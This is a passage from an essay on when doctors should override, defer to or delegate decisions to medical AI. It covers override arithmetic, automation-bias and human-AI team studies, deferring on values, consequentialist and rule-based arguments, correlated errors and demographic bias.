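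The two views seem to differ most when the doctor knows something that the system was not told. Suppose a system recommends the antibiotic trimethoprim for a woman's urinary infection, and she then mentions that she has just had a positive pregnancy test. Doctors avoid trimethoprim in early pregnancy because it interferes with folate, which the fetus needs. If preemption is taken literally, the doctor should prescribe it anyway, since the system's verdict has replaced the doctor's reasons for and against. Under Lange's fourth condition, the doctor should not prescribe it, which is the sensible answer.

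A defender of preemption can reach that answer too. The system's record comes from cases in which it had the important facts, so the record is poor evidence about a case in which it lacks one. Both sides can then recommend telling the system about the pregnancy and asking again, which Lange mentions as one way to bring the missing reason back in. This works well with a language model but is impossible with a system that accepts only images.

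A professional may have reason to override an AI system when they know a relevant fact that it lacks. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, after an example of Paul Meehl's. A formula may predict very well who will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. However, people see such exceptions too often. A doctor who has the same scan and notes as the system but reads them differently has no new fact to offer. If the doctor thinks the patient looks much sicker than the typed answers suggest, they may have one, even if they can't say exactly what it is.

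### The arithmetic of overriding

A doctor working with an AI system gets a different result from the system alone only in the cases where the doctor overrides it. This gives a simple formula:

*Team accuracy = AI accuracy + share of cases overridden × (doctor's accuracy − AI's accuracy in those cases)*

Whether a doctor's overrides improve on the AI's decisions depends on who is right more often in the overridden cases, not on who is more accurate overall. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the doctor overrides it in 15. If the AI is right in 9 of those 15 and the doctor in 5, the team loses 9 correct answers and gains 5, so it gets 86 cases right. A second doctor overrides the AI in only 5 cases, of which the AI is right in 1 and the doctor in 4, so that team gets 93 right. The second doctor might get only 70 of the 100 cases right when working alone, but the team's result doesn't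 depend on what the doctor would have said in the other 95.

The track-record argument relies on the assumption that a doctor who is less reliable than the system overall is also less reliable whenever the two disagree. That may not be true if the doctor can recognise the system's mistakes, but the argument is sound if the doctor cannot.

It is hard to recognise when to override an AI. A doctor who overrides it on a yes-or-no question is right exactly when the AI is wrong, so overriding improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the odds are nine to one that it is right before the doctor considers the case. By Bayes' rule, the doctor's reason for overriding must therefore be more than nine times as common among cases the AI gets wrong as among cases it gets right, or more than 99 times as common if the AI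 is right 99 per cent of the time. An unreported pregnancy could pass that test when the drug is harmful in pregnancy, but a vague feeling that the scan looks fine probably will not. Overriding is harder still when there are many possible answers, because the doctor can correctly reject the AI's answer and still choose another wrong one.

The formula weights all errors equally, so it can also count against a doctor who rightly overrides the system's advice. For example, a doctor is right to send patients with chest pain to hospital even if most of those trips prove unnecessary.

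### What happens when people have the last word

Experiments that measure the performance of the person, the AI and the two together show whether people override well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

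The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. One study in the analysis shows the difference clearly because it used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Effect of people's overrides |
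|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 points |

The last column follows from the override formula. The AI misidentified 27 per cent of the birds, so a gain of 17 points means people corrected well over half of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, people who supervise AI systems will tend to lose the ability to override them well as the systems overtake them, unless they have information that the systems lack.

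Most of the AI in that analysis was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October 2026 update covers 420 papers and shows the same pattern. Combinations did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and results varied greatly between experiments. Combinations tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That comparison is exploratory, but it is consistent with the arithmetic, since a person who does a separate part of the task doesn't have to guess when the AI is wrong.

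In 2009 Charles Friedman proposed, as the "fundamental theorem" of informatics, that a person with an information resource does better than the same person without one. Both meta-analyses support that. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a comment in a medical journal, argues that results of this kind contradict the theorem, but it takes the theorem to be the stronger claim that human and computer together outperform either alone.

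Physicians who use an AI do not always perform as well as the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Graders scored their reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. Physicians might have done far better by copying its answers, although the researchers had carefully prepared the prompts when they tested the model alone, while the physicians had to write their own.

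Goh and colleagues' trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions as untested explanations. *From Tool to Teammate* addressed poor prompting by giving physicians a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians in that trial did better than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but the trial did not show that they outperformed the AI alone. In another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about treatment that had no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than those without it, but again they did not clearly outperform the model alone.

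All of these were written cases. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, examined 461 real visits to a virtual clinic run with the Cedars-Sinai hospital group. An AI system questioned each patient by chat and suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician with access to these suggestions then saw the patient by video and decided what to do. Experienced doctors later rated the AI's advice as optimal in 77.1 per cent of visits and the physicians' decisions in 67.1 per cent. They judged the AI better in 20.8 per cent, the physician better in 11.3 per cent and the two equal in the rest.

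The physicians' decisions differed from the AI's advice in 43 per cent of visits. If the two scored equally whenever they agreed, the whole ten-point gap came from these visits, where the AI's advice was optimal about 23 percentage points more often than the physicians' decisions. These physicians seem to resemble the doctor who scores 86 in the example above. However, they had to scroll down to see the advice, and nobody recorded whether they did, so some of the apparent overrides may have come from doctors who never saw it.

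The study has other weaknesses. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and more than half of the disagreements needed a third rater. K Health, the system's maker, paid for the study, and its employees took part in the rating. The study did not follow up with patients. The system also withheld its advice in 133 other visits where it could not determine with confidence whether the patient needed emergency care, so the comparison leaves out some of the hardest decisions. Withholding advice is a useful way to divide the work, since the doctor then doesn't have to detect the system's uncertainty.

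When the physician did worse, the raters usually cited a skipped test, a departure from guidelines (such as prescribing antibiotics for a virus) or a failure to send the patient to be seen in person. They often favoured the physician because the patient's story had changed since the chat, or because something was visible on video, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye. Both of these reasons are cases of Lange's fourth condition. Physicians also avoided some needless emergency department visits, which is harder to explain by new information and suggests that they sometimes weighed the same facts better than the AI.

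### Following bad advice

Doctors can also go wrong by failing to override the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes measuring this automation bias by counting how often someone abandons a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI ratings. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

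In another experiment from the same paper, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had. Part of what looks like excessive trust in machines may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice.

Training does not seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received correct recommendations throughout. The other received recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases and scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. But the trial had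 no group without AI, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to doctors being misled. Some presumably were, while others may only have lacked the good advice that the first group received.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compares doctors' diagnoses with and without sight of an AI assistant's suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant's suggestions appeared on screen in some consultations, and it ran unseen in the background in the rest. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6 per cent of the time with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8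 per cent if they could not. That difference could be due to chance, but doctors often made the assistant's mistake without seeing its suggestion. Much of the agreement with a mistaken AI would therefore have happened anyway, because the same cases mislead both.

Effort also affects whether people correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They were less likely to fix its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

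Simply telling doctors to be more sceptical would not solve this, because they already reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that highly trained experts show it most strongly. More scepticism would lead doctors to accept less bad advice but reject more good advice. A signal that helps them tell the two apart would be more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one with 72 doctors and six cases, in three of which the AI's advice contained serious errors. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a 95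 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

This applies Lange's third condition in practice, since the doctors' warning came from other authorities. But those authorities were also AI systems, and if they make the same mistakes as the first, the light will be green when it should be red. The first AI was also wrong in half of all cases, far more often than a good system would be. With a good system, the light would rarely be red, and people may stop looking at it.

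### Deferring about values

The overrides discussed so far have all concerned questions with a correct answer. A doctor might also defer to an AI system about whether a dying patient should have aggressive treatment or comfort care. Many philosophers see nothing odd in deferring to an expert about the chance of survival but think there is something wrong with deferring about what one ought to do.

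Alison Hills gives the best-known explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now *know* that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which includes the ability to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to reach the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons differ slightly. Someone without that ability can do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

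A doctor who adopts a system's verdict that comfort care is right is in Eleanor's position. If the patient's daughter asks whether it would still be right if the infection responded to antibiotics, the doctor has to ask the system again. Hills doesn't object to advice that one considers on its merits, though. A doctor who reads a language model's argument, checks it against the facts and comes to understand why it is convincing is no longer deferring. Hills's objection is therefore to adopting an AI's verdict without understanding the reasons for it, and it would still apply if the system were more accurate.

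The weight of Hills's reason against deference is disputed. David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that if someone else's moral judgement is more reliable than mine, acting on my own exposes other people to a greater risk that I will wrong them, and that running this risk for the sake of my own moral understanding would be self-indulgent. This is a strong reply in medicine, where the doctor's mistakes harm the patient. It shows that Hills has identified at most a reason that a large enough difference in reliability could outweigh.

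However, Enoch's argument requires some evidence that the adviser is more reliable, and there is no reference standard for choices between values against which to establish a track record. A doctor might still come to trust a colleague or an AI system whose moral advice has repeatedly seemed right after careful thought, but this evidence is weaker because it relies on the doctor's own judgement, which is in question.

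In many clinical decisions, the doctor should defer to the patient on values. A competent patient who would rather have six good months than twelve bad ones does not need to persuade the doctor that this preference is correct. An AI system that substitutes its own preference takes that choice away from the patient, whether or not the doctor understands the system's reasons.

### Rankings and the patient's own priorities

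In *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), Rosalind McDougall warned that AI could bring back the paternalism that patients had spent decades resisting, with computers instead of doctors deciding what is best for them. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. Suppose one drug gives an average of twenty months of life, many of them in hospital, and another gives fourteen months, mostly at home. A system that ranks the first drug higher assumes that survival matters most. If the doctor presents the ranking as a medical finding, the patient may never learn that it depends on a value judgement.

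Better design can largely meet McDougall's objection to AI. McDougall proposed "value-flexible" systems, in which the patient's priorities shape the ranking of treatments. This is much easier now than in 2019, because a patient can discuss those priorities with a language model in ordinary conversation and have it explain how they would change the ranking. Human doctors also rank treatments by their own values, often without noticing, so removing the AI would not make the advice neutral.

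Until a system asks what the patient wants, a doctor has a reason to override it that is unrelated to its accuracy. A doctor who recommends the fourteen-month drug to a patient who wants to be at home is not implying that the system miscalculated survival, but an audit that used survival or guidelines as its standard would count the decision as an error. Overrides about facts and overrides about values therefore need separate records. The Malaysian magistrate who raised a recommended sentence from ten months to twelve as a warning to others made an override about values, and the formula cannot be used to judge whether it was an improvement.

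Asking about someone's values may not settle the decision. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 adults in Britain and the United States, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user must choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because going shows care. The second also recommended the party, but because attending would improve the user's reputation. The third recommended staying at home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

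Participants chose the third kind of adviser, which used their own values to argue for the opposite decision, 40 per cent of the time. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and the decision those values seemed to favour 31 per cent of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29 per cent of the time. Perhaps they wanted an alternative that took their priorities seriously. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire rather than asking for it, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" option all along. Either way, a value as general as caring for others can support both sides of a choice. Even after asking a patient what matters most, a system could use the answer to argue for either treatment, and the patient or doctor would need to judge whether the argument is good.

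The participants were also less willing to hand over a decision than to ask for advice. In six new situations, such as answering a hurtful message or screening job applicants, they refused all three advisers 12 per cent of the time when choosing one to consult, and 38 per cent of the time when choosing one to act for them. The choices were hypothetical, and in most cases people did let an adviser act. But the adviser that shared both their values and their apparent decision was no more popular for this role than the others, so closer agreement was not enough to persuade those who refused.

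## The argument that better outcomes justify delegation

People may refuse to hand a decision to an AI system even if it would decide better than anyone else. On one consequentialist argument, a hospital or government that refuses on its patients' behalf exposes them to avoidable harm and so does wrong. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI system decides better than the professional.
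2. It also decides better than the professional and the system together.
3. The decision should go to whoever can be expected to produce the most benefit.
4. So delegating the decision to the system is permissible, and refusing to do so is wrong.

The most prominent case for the first two premises is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They argue that language models already rival or outperform physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some of this work alone, perhaps much of it, by 2030.

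Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) takes most of its evidence for the first premise from simulated cases, as it acknowledges. One exception it cites is a 2023 trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. For the second premise, the article relies on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians with AI did not outperform AI alone. The review's finding is weaker than evidence that adding a physician makes results worse.

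The article also sets aside some contrary evidence, including a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI. The stated reason is that 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The article's favourable studies also used models that are now outdated, but discounting only the contrary ones is less one-sided than it sounds. If an old model beat the doctors, its successors probably would too, whereas an old model's defeat is weak evidence of how newer models would perform.

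Two of the four authors could profit if regulators allowed AI to treat patients on its own. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. His father, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist who has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. Their financial interest is a reason to check how the four chose which studies to cite, though it doesn't make those studies wrong. The physician Vinay Prasad, who finds the article's central claim plausible, considers such conflicts of interest common in *JAMA*.

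The article is mainly a prediction, so the third premise has to come from moral theory. If only the act with the best consequences is right, delegation is a duty whenever it is permissible. Some consequentialists require only that an act do enough good, and they could accept that delegation is permissible without accepting that it is a duty. Any duty would also fall more on institutions than on patients, since an adult who prefers a less accurate human doctor bears most of the risk. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, a follow-up essay from Khosla Ventures that Vinod Khosla co-wrote, asks only for a willingness to experiment with care that puts "AI in control", which is less than a duty.

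### What a doctor does besides deciding

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, replied to the article in a post called *On Straw Men and Doormen*. The title refers to the "doorman fallacy", the advertising executive Rory Sutherland's term for the mistake of reducing a role to its most visible task. Kinkead's *AI and the Hotel Doorman* recounts the example of a hotel that defines its doorman's job as opening the door and installs an automatic door. The hotel then finds that the doorman also hailed taxis, kept the entrance safe, recognised regular guests and signalled the hotel's status.

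Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when somebody gives it "a curated set of facts", and that doctors who intervene may hinder it. But Wachter argues that patients usually don't know which facts matter, and cites the experiment by Bean and colleagues in which people using a chatbot did far worse than the chatbot alone. Wachter also thinks the article neglects what doctors contribute beyond diagnosing patients and choosing treatments.

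Emanuel and Baker-Butler, without the Khoslas, responded in September on Wachter's blog, in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). On the first point, they raise the familiar objection that Bean's participants were not ill themselves. They add that in the trial of Google's AMIE with patient-actors, expert physicians rated AMIE's questioning about the main complaint favourably in 97 per cent of cases, and the doctors' questioning in 50 per cent. Wachter now expects AI to learn to make sense of a messy case, so the two sides disagree on this point mainly about timing.

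They disagree more deeply about the doorman. Emanuel and Baker-Butler write that keeping doormen "doesn't cause deaths", whereas keeping doctors in charge does. They cite an estimate of about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and studies in which 15 to 35 per cent of older people living outside institutions had prescriptions for drugs that American geriatricians consider inappropriate at their age. They compare a doctor supervising an AI to a person driving a car with automatic safety features, and say such cars kill 70 per cent more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

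This is a good reply if patients would lose mostly comfort and ceremony without the doctor, since few people would trade many lives for those. But doctors also affect health in ways other than diagnosis, such as noticing that a patient can't afford a drug or persuading a frightened one to have an operation. Deaths per mile come close to measuring a driver's whole service, because passengers want little except a safe arrival, but the rate of correct diagnoses measures only part of what a doctor does. The total number of doctors' mistakes doesn't show how many delegation would prevent, because it includes mistakes that an AI would also make.

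The argument therefore depends on what "better" means. The evidence for the first two premises concerns particular tasks, while the third premise concerns overall benefit. The conclusion follows only if a system that is better at those tasks also leaves patients better off without everything else the doctor did. Showing this requires trials that track patients' health under the whole arrangement, which Ranji also calls for. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that Eric Topol, a cardiologist who is generally enthusiastic about medical AI, said the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven".

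The doorman fallacy does not prove that the remaining work needs a doctor, or even a person. A hotel can hire a guard and let guests order taxis by phone. Kolata (2026) reports in *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* that Jonathan Chen, an internist at Stanford, practices with a chatbot before difficult conversations, such as talking to a dying patient about a feeding tube, and is uneasy at how good it is. The physician John Lantos found as a patient that his doctors were excellent at high-tech interventions, but that chatbots were better at helping him understand what was going on. Wachter's objection therefore depends on whether the remaining work still gets done. It gives a hospital reason to find out what its doctors do before it stops asking them to decide, and to make sure that someone or something still does it.

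### When one fault reaches everyone

A fault in one widely used AI system can harm all its patients in the same way, whereas the mistakes of thousands of doctors vary. Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters to a consequentialist. Suppose a health service has 100,000 patients a year. Its doctors would misjudge 10,000 of them and an AI system would misjudge 5,000. The system also has a 2 per cent chance each year of developing a fault that causes 20,000 further errors.

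| | Errors if doctors decide | Errors if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Year without the fault (98% chance) | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Year with the fault (2% chance) | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Expected errors per year | 10,000 | 5,400 |

A 2 per cent annual chance of a fault that causes 20,000 errors adds 400 expected errors a year, but the AI still has far fewer expected errors overall. The chance of a fault would have to reach 25 per cent a year to cancel this advantage. Anyone who objects to the AI because of shared faults must therefore argue that errors do more harm when they occur together in one bad year, or that nobody would notice the fault for a long time.

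Concentration can make each error worse. If 20,000 people receive the same harmful drug in the same months, hospitals may run out of beds for them, and patients who seek a second opinion may get the same wrong answer from the same system. But an error caused by the fault would have to do 12.5 times as much harm as an ordinary one to cancel the AI's advantage. Some people would accept more errors on average to avoid any chance of a disaster. A utilitarian who simply adds up expected well-being has no reason to make that trade, apart from the extra harm a disaster causes.

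A fault that goes undetected for three years instead of one causes 60,000 errors instead of 20,000. On these numbers, it would have to last more than a decade before the system made more errors than doctors. Errors in medicine have lasted that long without any AI. For decades, doctors and childcare experts advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which raises the risk of sudden infant death. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues estimated in 2005 that a systematic review of the evidence available by 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in Britain alone. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and teachers, so a fair comparison has to include the faults they share.

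Buying systems from several companies gives less protection against shared errors than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

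A doctor who approves each case may not notice a shared fault either. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study, led by Sarah Jabbour, that gave 457 American clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure with predictions from a deliberately biased AI. The clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate with these predictions than without them, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help.

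It would be more effective to have doctors judge a random sample of cases before they see the AI's answer. In the illustration, if the question is yes-or-no and the doctors' errors are independent of the AI's, the doctors would disagree with the AI in about 14 per cent of cases in a normal year and 30 per cent in a year with the fault. A few hundred cases would be enough to detect the difference. The danger of shared errors is therefore a reason to have some doctors judge cases independently, but a poor reason to have a doctor approve every case.

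### Unequal errors

A fault that affects only a small group is harder to find, because the overall figures may still look good. A well-known example is a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) that the program used predicted medical costs as a measure of need. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

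Language models can make biased recommendations without any such choice of target. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the description of the patient. The models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as high-income. For some groups of gay, bisexual and transgender patients, they suggested mental health assessments six to seven times as often as clinically indicated.

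People also describe illness in different ways. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, argues that triage systems can be good at spotting someone at risk of a heart attack but fail a woman who says only that she is "just off". A doctor may miss her too, but a system trained on well-described symptoms could miss everyone who describes symptoms the way she does.

Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 patients in the illustration belong to a minority, and that doctors misjudge 10 per cent of every group. Leaving the rare fault aside, the AI misjudges 1,500 of the minority and 3,500 of the other 90,000. It halves the errors overall but makes the minority worse off. If the only choice is between doctors for everyone and AI for everyone, a utilitarian must choose the AI. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, might not. But sending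 the minority to doctors and everyone else to the AI would give only 4,500 errors, so even the utilitarian has a reason against delegating every case. However, the health service would then be assigning patients to doctors or machines by group, which many would resent, including some of those it protected.

Repairing the system would be better, and it is often easier than changing the habits of thousands of doctors. Obermeyer's team worked with the program's manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. AI can also correct an inequality in human practice. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays doctors grade as equally severe. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict pain directly from the X-rays. It detected damage that the standard grading missed, and its scores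 accounted for 43 per cent of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9 per cent for the standard grading.

### Trust

Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, is testing AI in six states to decide whether certain procedures are justified. It refused three times to pay for a spinal injection for Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle who is in pain whenever he is on his feet. After the third refusal, Magnuson learned that AI had made the decision. "I was outraged," he told Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*. Medicare promises in its description of the pilot that a licensed clinician will make the final decision to refuse, but this evidently did not reassure him. He had also just been denied treatment, and a patient whom the system approved at once might never have asked who decided.

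Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and told them that it came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed that an AI was involved, even alongside a doctor. Such distrust can harm patients if it leads them to ignore good advice, and the result suggests that involving a doctor may not remove the distrust.

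Emanuel concedes that people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine", as Southwick reports. A few early deaths could therefore turn the public against a system that saves lives overall. KevinMD's *Gradually then suddenly* (2026) reports that Wachter takes Waymo as a model because it built trust step by step, an approach that could help medical AI avoid a catastrophic setback. For a consequentialist, the risk of a backlash is a good reason to introduce AI gradually but a weaker reason to refuse it permanently, since trust can change with experience and the patients whom a better system would have saved also count.

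### The promise of more time for care

Supporters of medical AI often add that it will free doctors to attend to their patients. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, hopes that less clerical work and screen time will restore humanity to medicine. A doctor interviewed in KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn* describes looking patients in the eye while an AI scribe writes the notes.

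Those benefits come from delegating paperwork, and so far they look modest. In a randomised trial with 238 physicians, Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025) found that one AI scribe cut the time spent on notes by about 10 per cent compared with usual practice, while another made no significant difference. Delegating the judgement itself could free much more time, but the doctor doesn't control how that time is used. Sparrow and Hatherley (2025), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, argue that the promise of AI in medicine rests on implausible assumptions about the economic pressures in health care. A manager who finds ten spare minutes in each appointment can book more patients or employ fewer doctors. The title of Walker and Gorenstein's (2026) interview with Wachter, *‘We Can’t Afford All These Humans’*, reflects that pressure, though Wachter still hopes for a "golden age" of medicine.

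Joshua Hatherley's thesis *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that AI systems are more likely to damage trust, empathy and communication between doctors and patients than to improve them. This prediction depends heavily on how hospitals use the systems. If doctors used the time AI saves to see more patients, that would not always be a loss, because where there is a waiting list, the extra patient may gain more from ten minutes than the first patient loses. But without a guarantee about how the time will be used, supporters of delegation should not count it as both longer conversations and lower costs.

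### When there is no doctor to ask

The World Health Organization expects the world to be short of about 11 million health workers by 2030. For someone who cannot reach a doctor, the argument no longer needs its second premise, and the first is easier to satisfy because the AI only has to do better than what that person would otherwise do. An objection that succeeds in a well-staffed hospital, such as that consulting a machine is lonely, may fail here because the patient would otherwise have had no consultation.

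The AI still has to be better than the real alternative, and the chatbots in Bean's study were not. A correct diagnosis does little good if the patient can't get the treatment, and false reassurance could stop someone from making a long but necessary journey to hospital.

An area may lack a doctor because of a government's decision. A government that closes a rural clinic because an app is cheaper cannot then justify the app by pointing out that the area has no clinic. Wachter's *A Giant Leap* describes AI-only care as medicine's "economy class", while more privileged patients get physicians aided by AI. A consequentialist would still prefer AI-only care to no care, and would find it hard to defend withholding the app from today's patients in the hope of a future clinic. But the app should be compared with every option the government has, such as a nurse working with the AI.

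### Rules that keep people deciding

All these arguments compare the consequences of one choice at a time. Rule consequentialism instead judges an act by whether it follows rules that would have good consequences if people generally accepted them. In Brad Hooker's version, set out in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the best expected consequences if nearly everyone accepted it. An act can therefore be wrong even when it would do the most good on that occasion.

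This could support a duty to keep human decision-makers. One hospital that delegates its diagnoses loses little, because doctors elsewhere can still check the system and take over if it fails. If every hospital delegates, there may be no doctors left who can do this. Emanuel himself notes that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers offline, but doctors who never make the decisions may lose that skill. A stricter rule is also harder to bend than "delegate whenever the system is better", which leaves a hospital under pressure to save money to judge whether its own system qualifies.

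The traditional objection to rule-consequentialism is that it makes no sense to follow a rule for its good effects when breaking it would do more good. J. J. C. Smart called following the rule in such cases "rule worship". Hooker replies that people who decide case by case make mistakes and find excuses, and that others can't rely on them. He accepts that this reply has limits, because the best code would also let people break its ordinary rules to prevent a disaster.

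In the illustration, requiring doctors to decide every case also causes 4,600 more expected errors a year than delegation. If doctors decided a random tenth of the cases, there would be only 460 more, and the doctors would keep up their skills and provide the independent check that exposes shared faults. The patients in that tenth would face a higher risk of error for everyone else's benefit, which seems unfair unless they volunteered. Volunteers, however, might not be typical enough to show how well the system was working.

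A health service could avoid even that drawback by having doctors record what they would have decided while the AI's decision took effect. The doctors would keep practising and could still detect faults. If this works, the consequences give a reason to keep people who are *able* to decide, but no reason to leave any actual decision to them. However, people may judge less carefully when nothing depends on their answer.

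Two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, think doctors must keep making treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. They argue that accepting the risk and owning the outcome are responsibilities that AI cannot assume, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). A rule consequentialist could agree if owning the outcome made doctors decide more carefully or helped injured patients get redress. If doctors should own the outcome even when that makes nobody better off, the reason cannot be consequentialist.

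## Whether people are owed a decision by a human being

Many deontologists think that letting an AI system decide a case may wrong the defendant or patient even if the best judge or doctor would have made the same decision, because people can have a claim to a certain kind of treatment as well as to a good result. Deontology can also support the opposite conclusion, that a professional has a duty to use the AI.

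### Taking on the decision

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a correct AI verdict can wrong the person it concerns. The argument relies on the idea of recognition respect, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished in 1977 from the esteem that people earn by doing something well. Everyone is entitled to recognition respect simply as a person, and others show it by giving that fact its proper weight when they decide how to act. Susienka applies it to high-stakes decisions by someone who already has a duty to the person concerned, such as a doctor or a judge:

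1. The doctor or judge owes the person recognition respect.
2. In a high-stakes decision, this requires a moral agent who understands what the decision means for this person's life and takes it on as their own. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight".
3. An AI system cannot do this, because it is not self-conscious and does not share human vulnerability.
4. So if an AI system alone decides the case, it fails to give the person the respect they are due, even if the verdict is correct.

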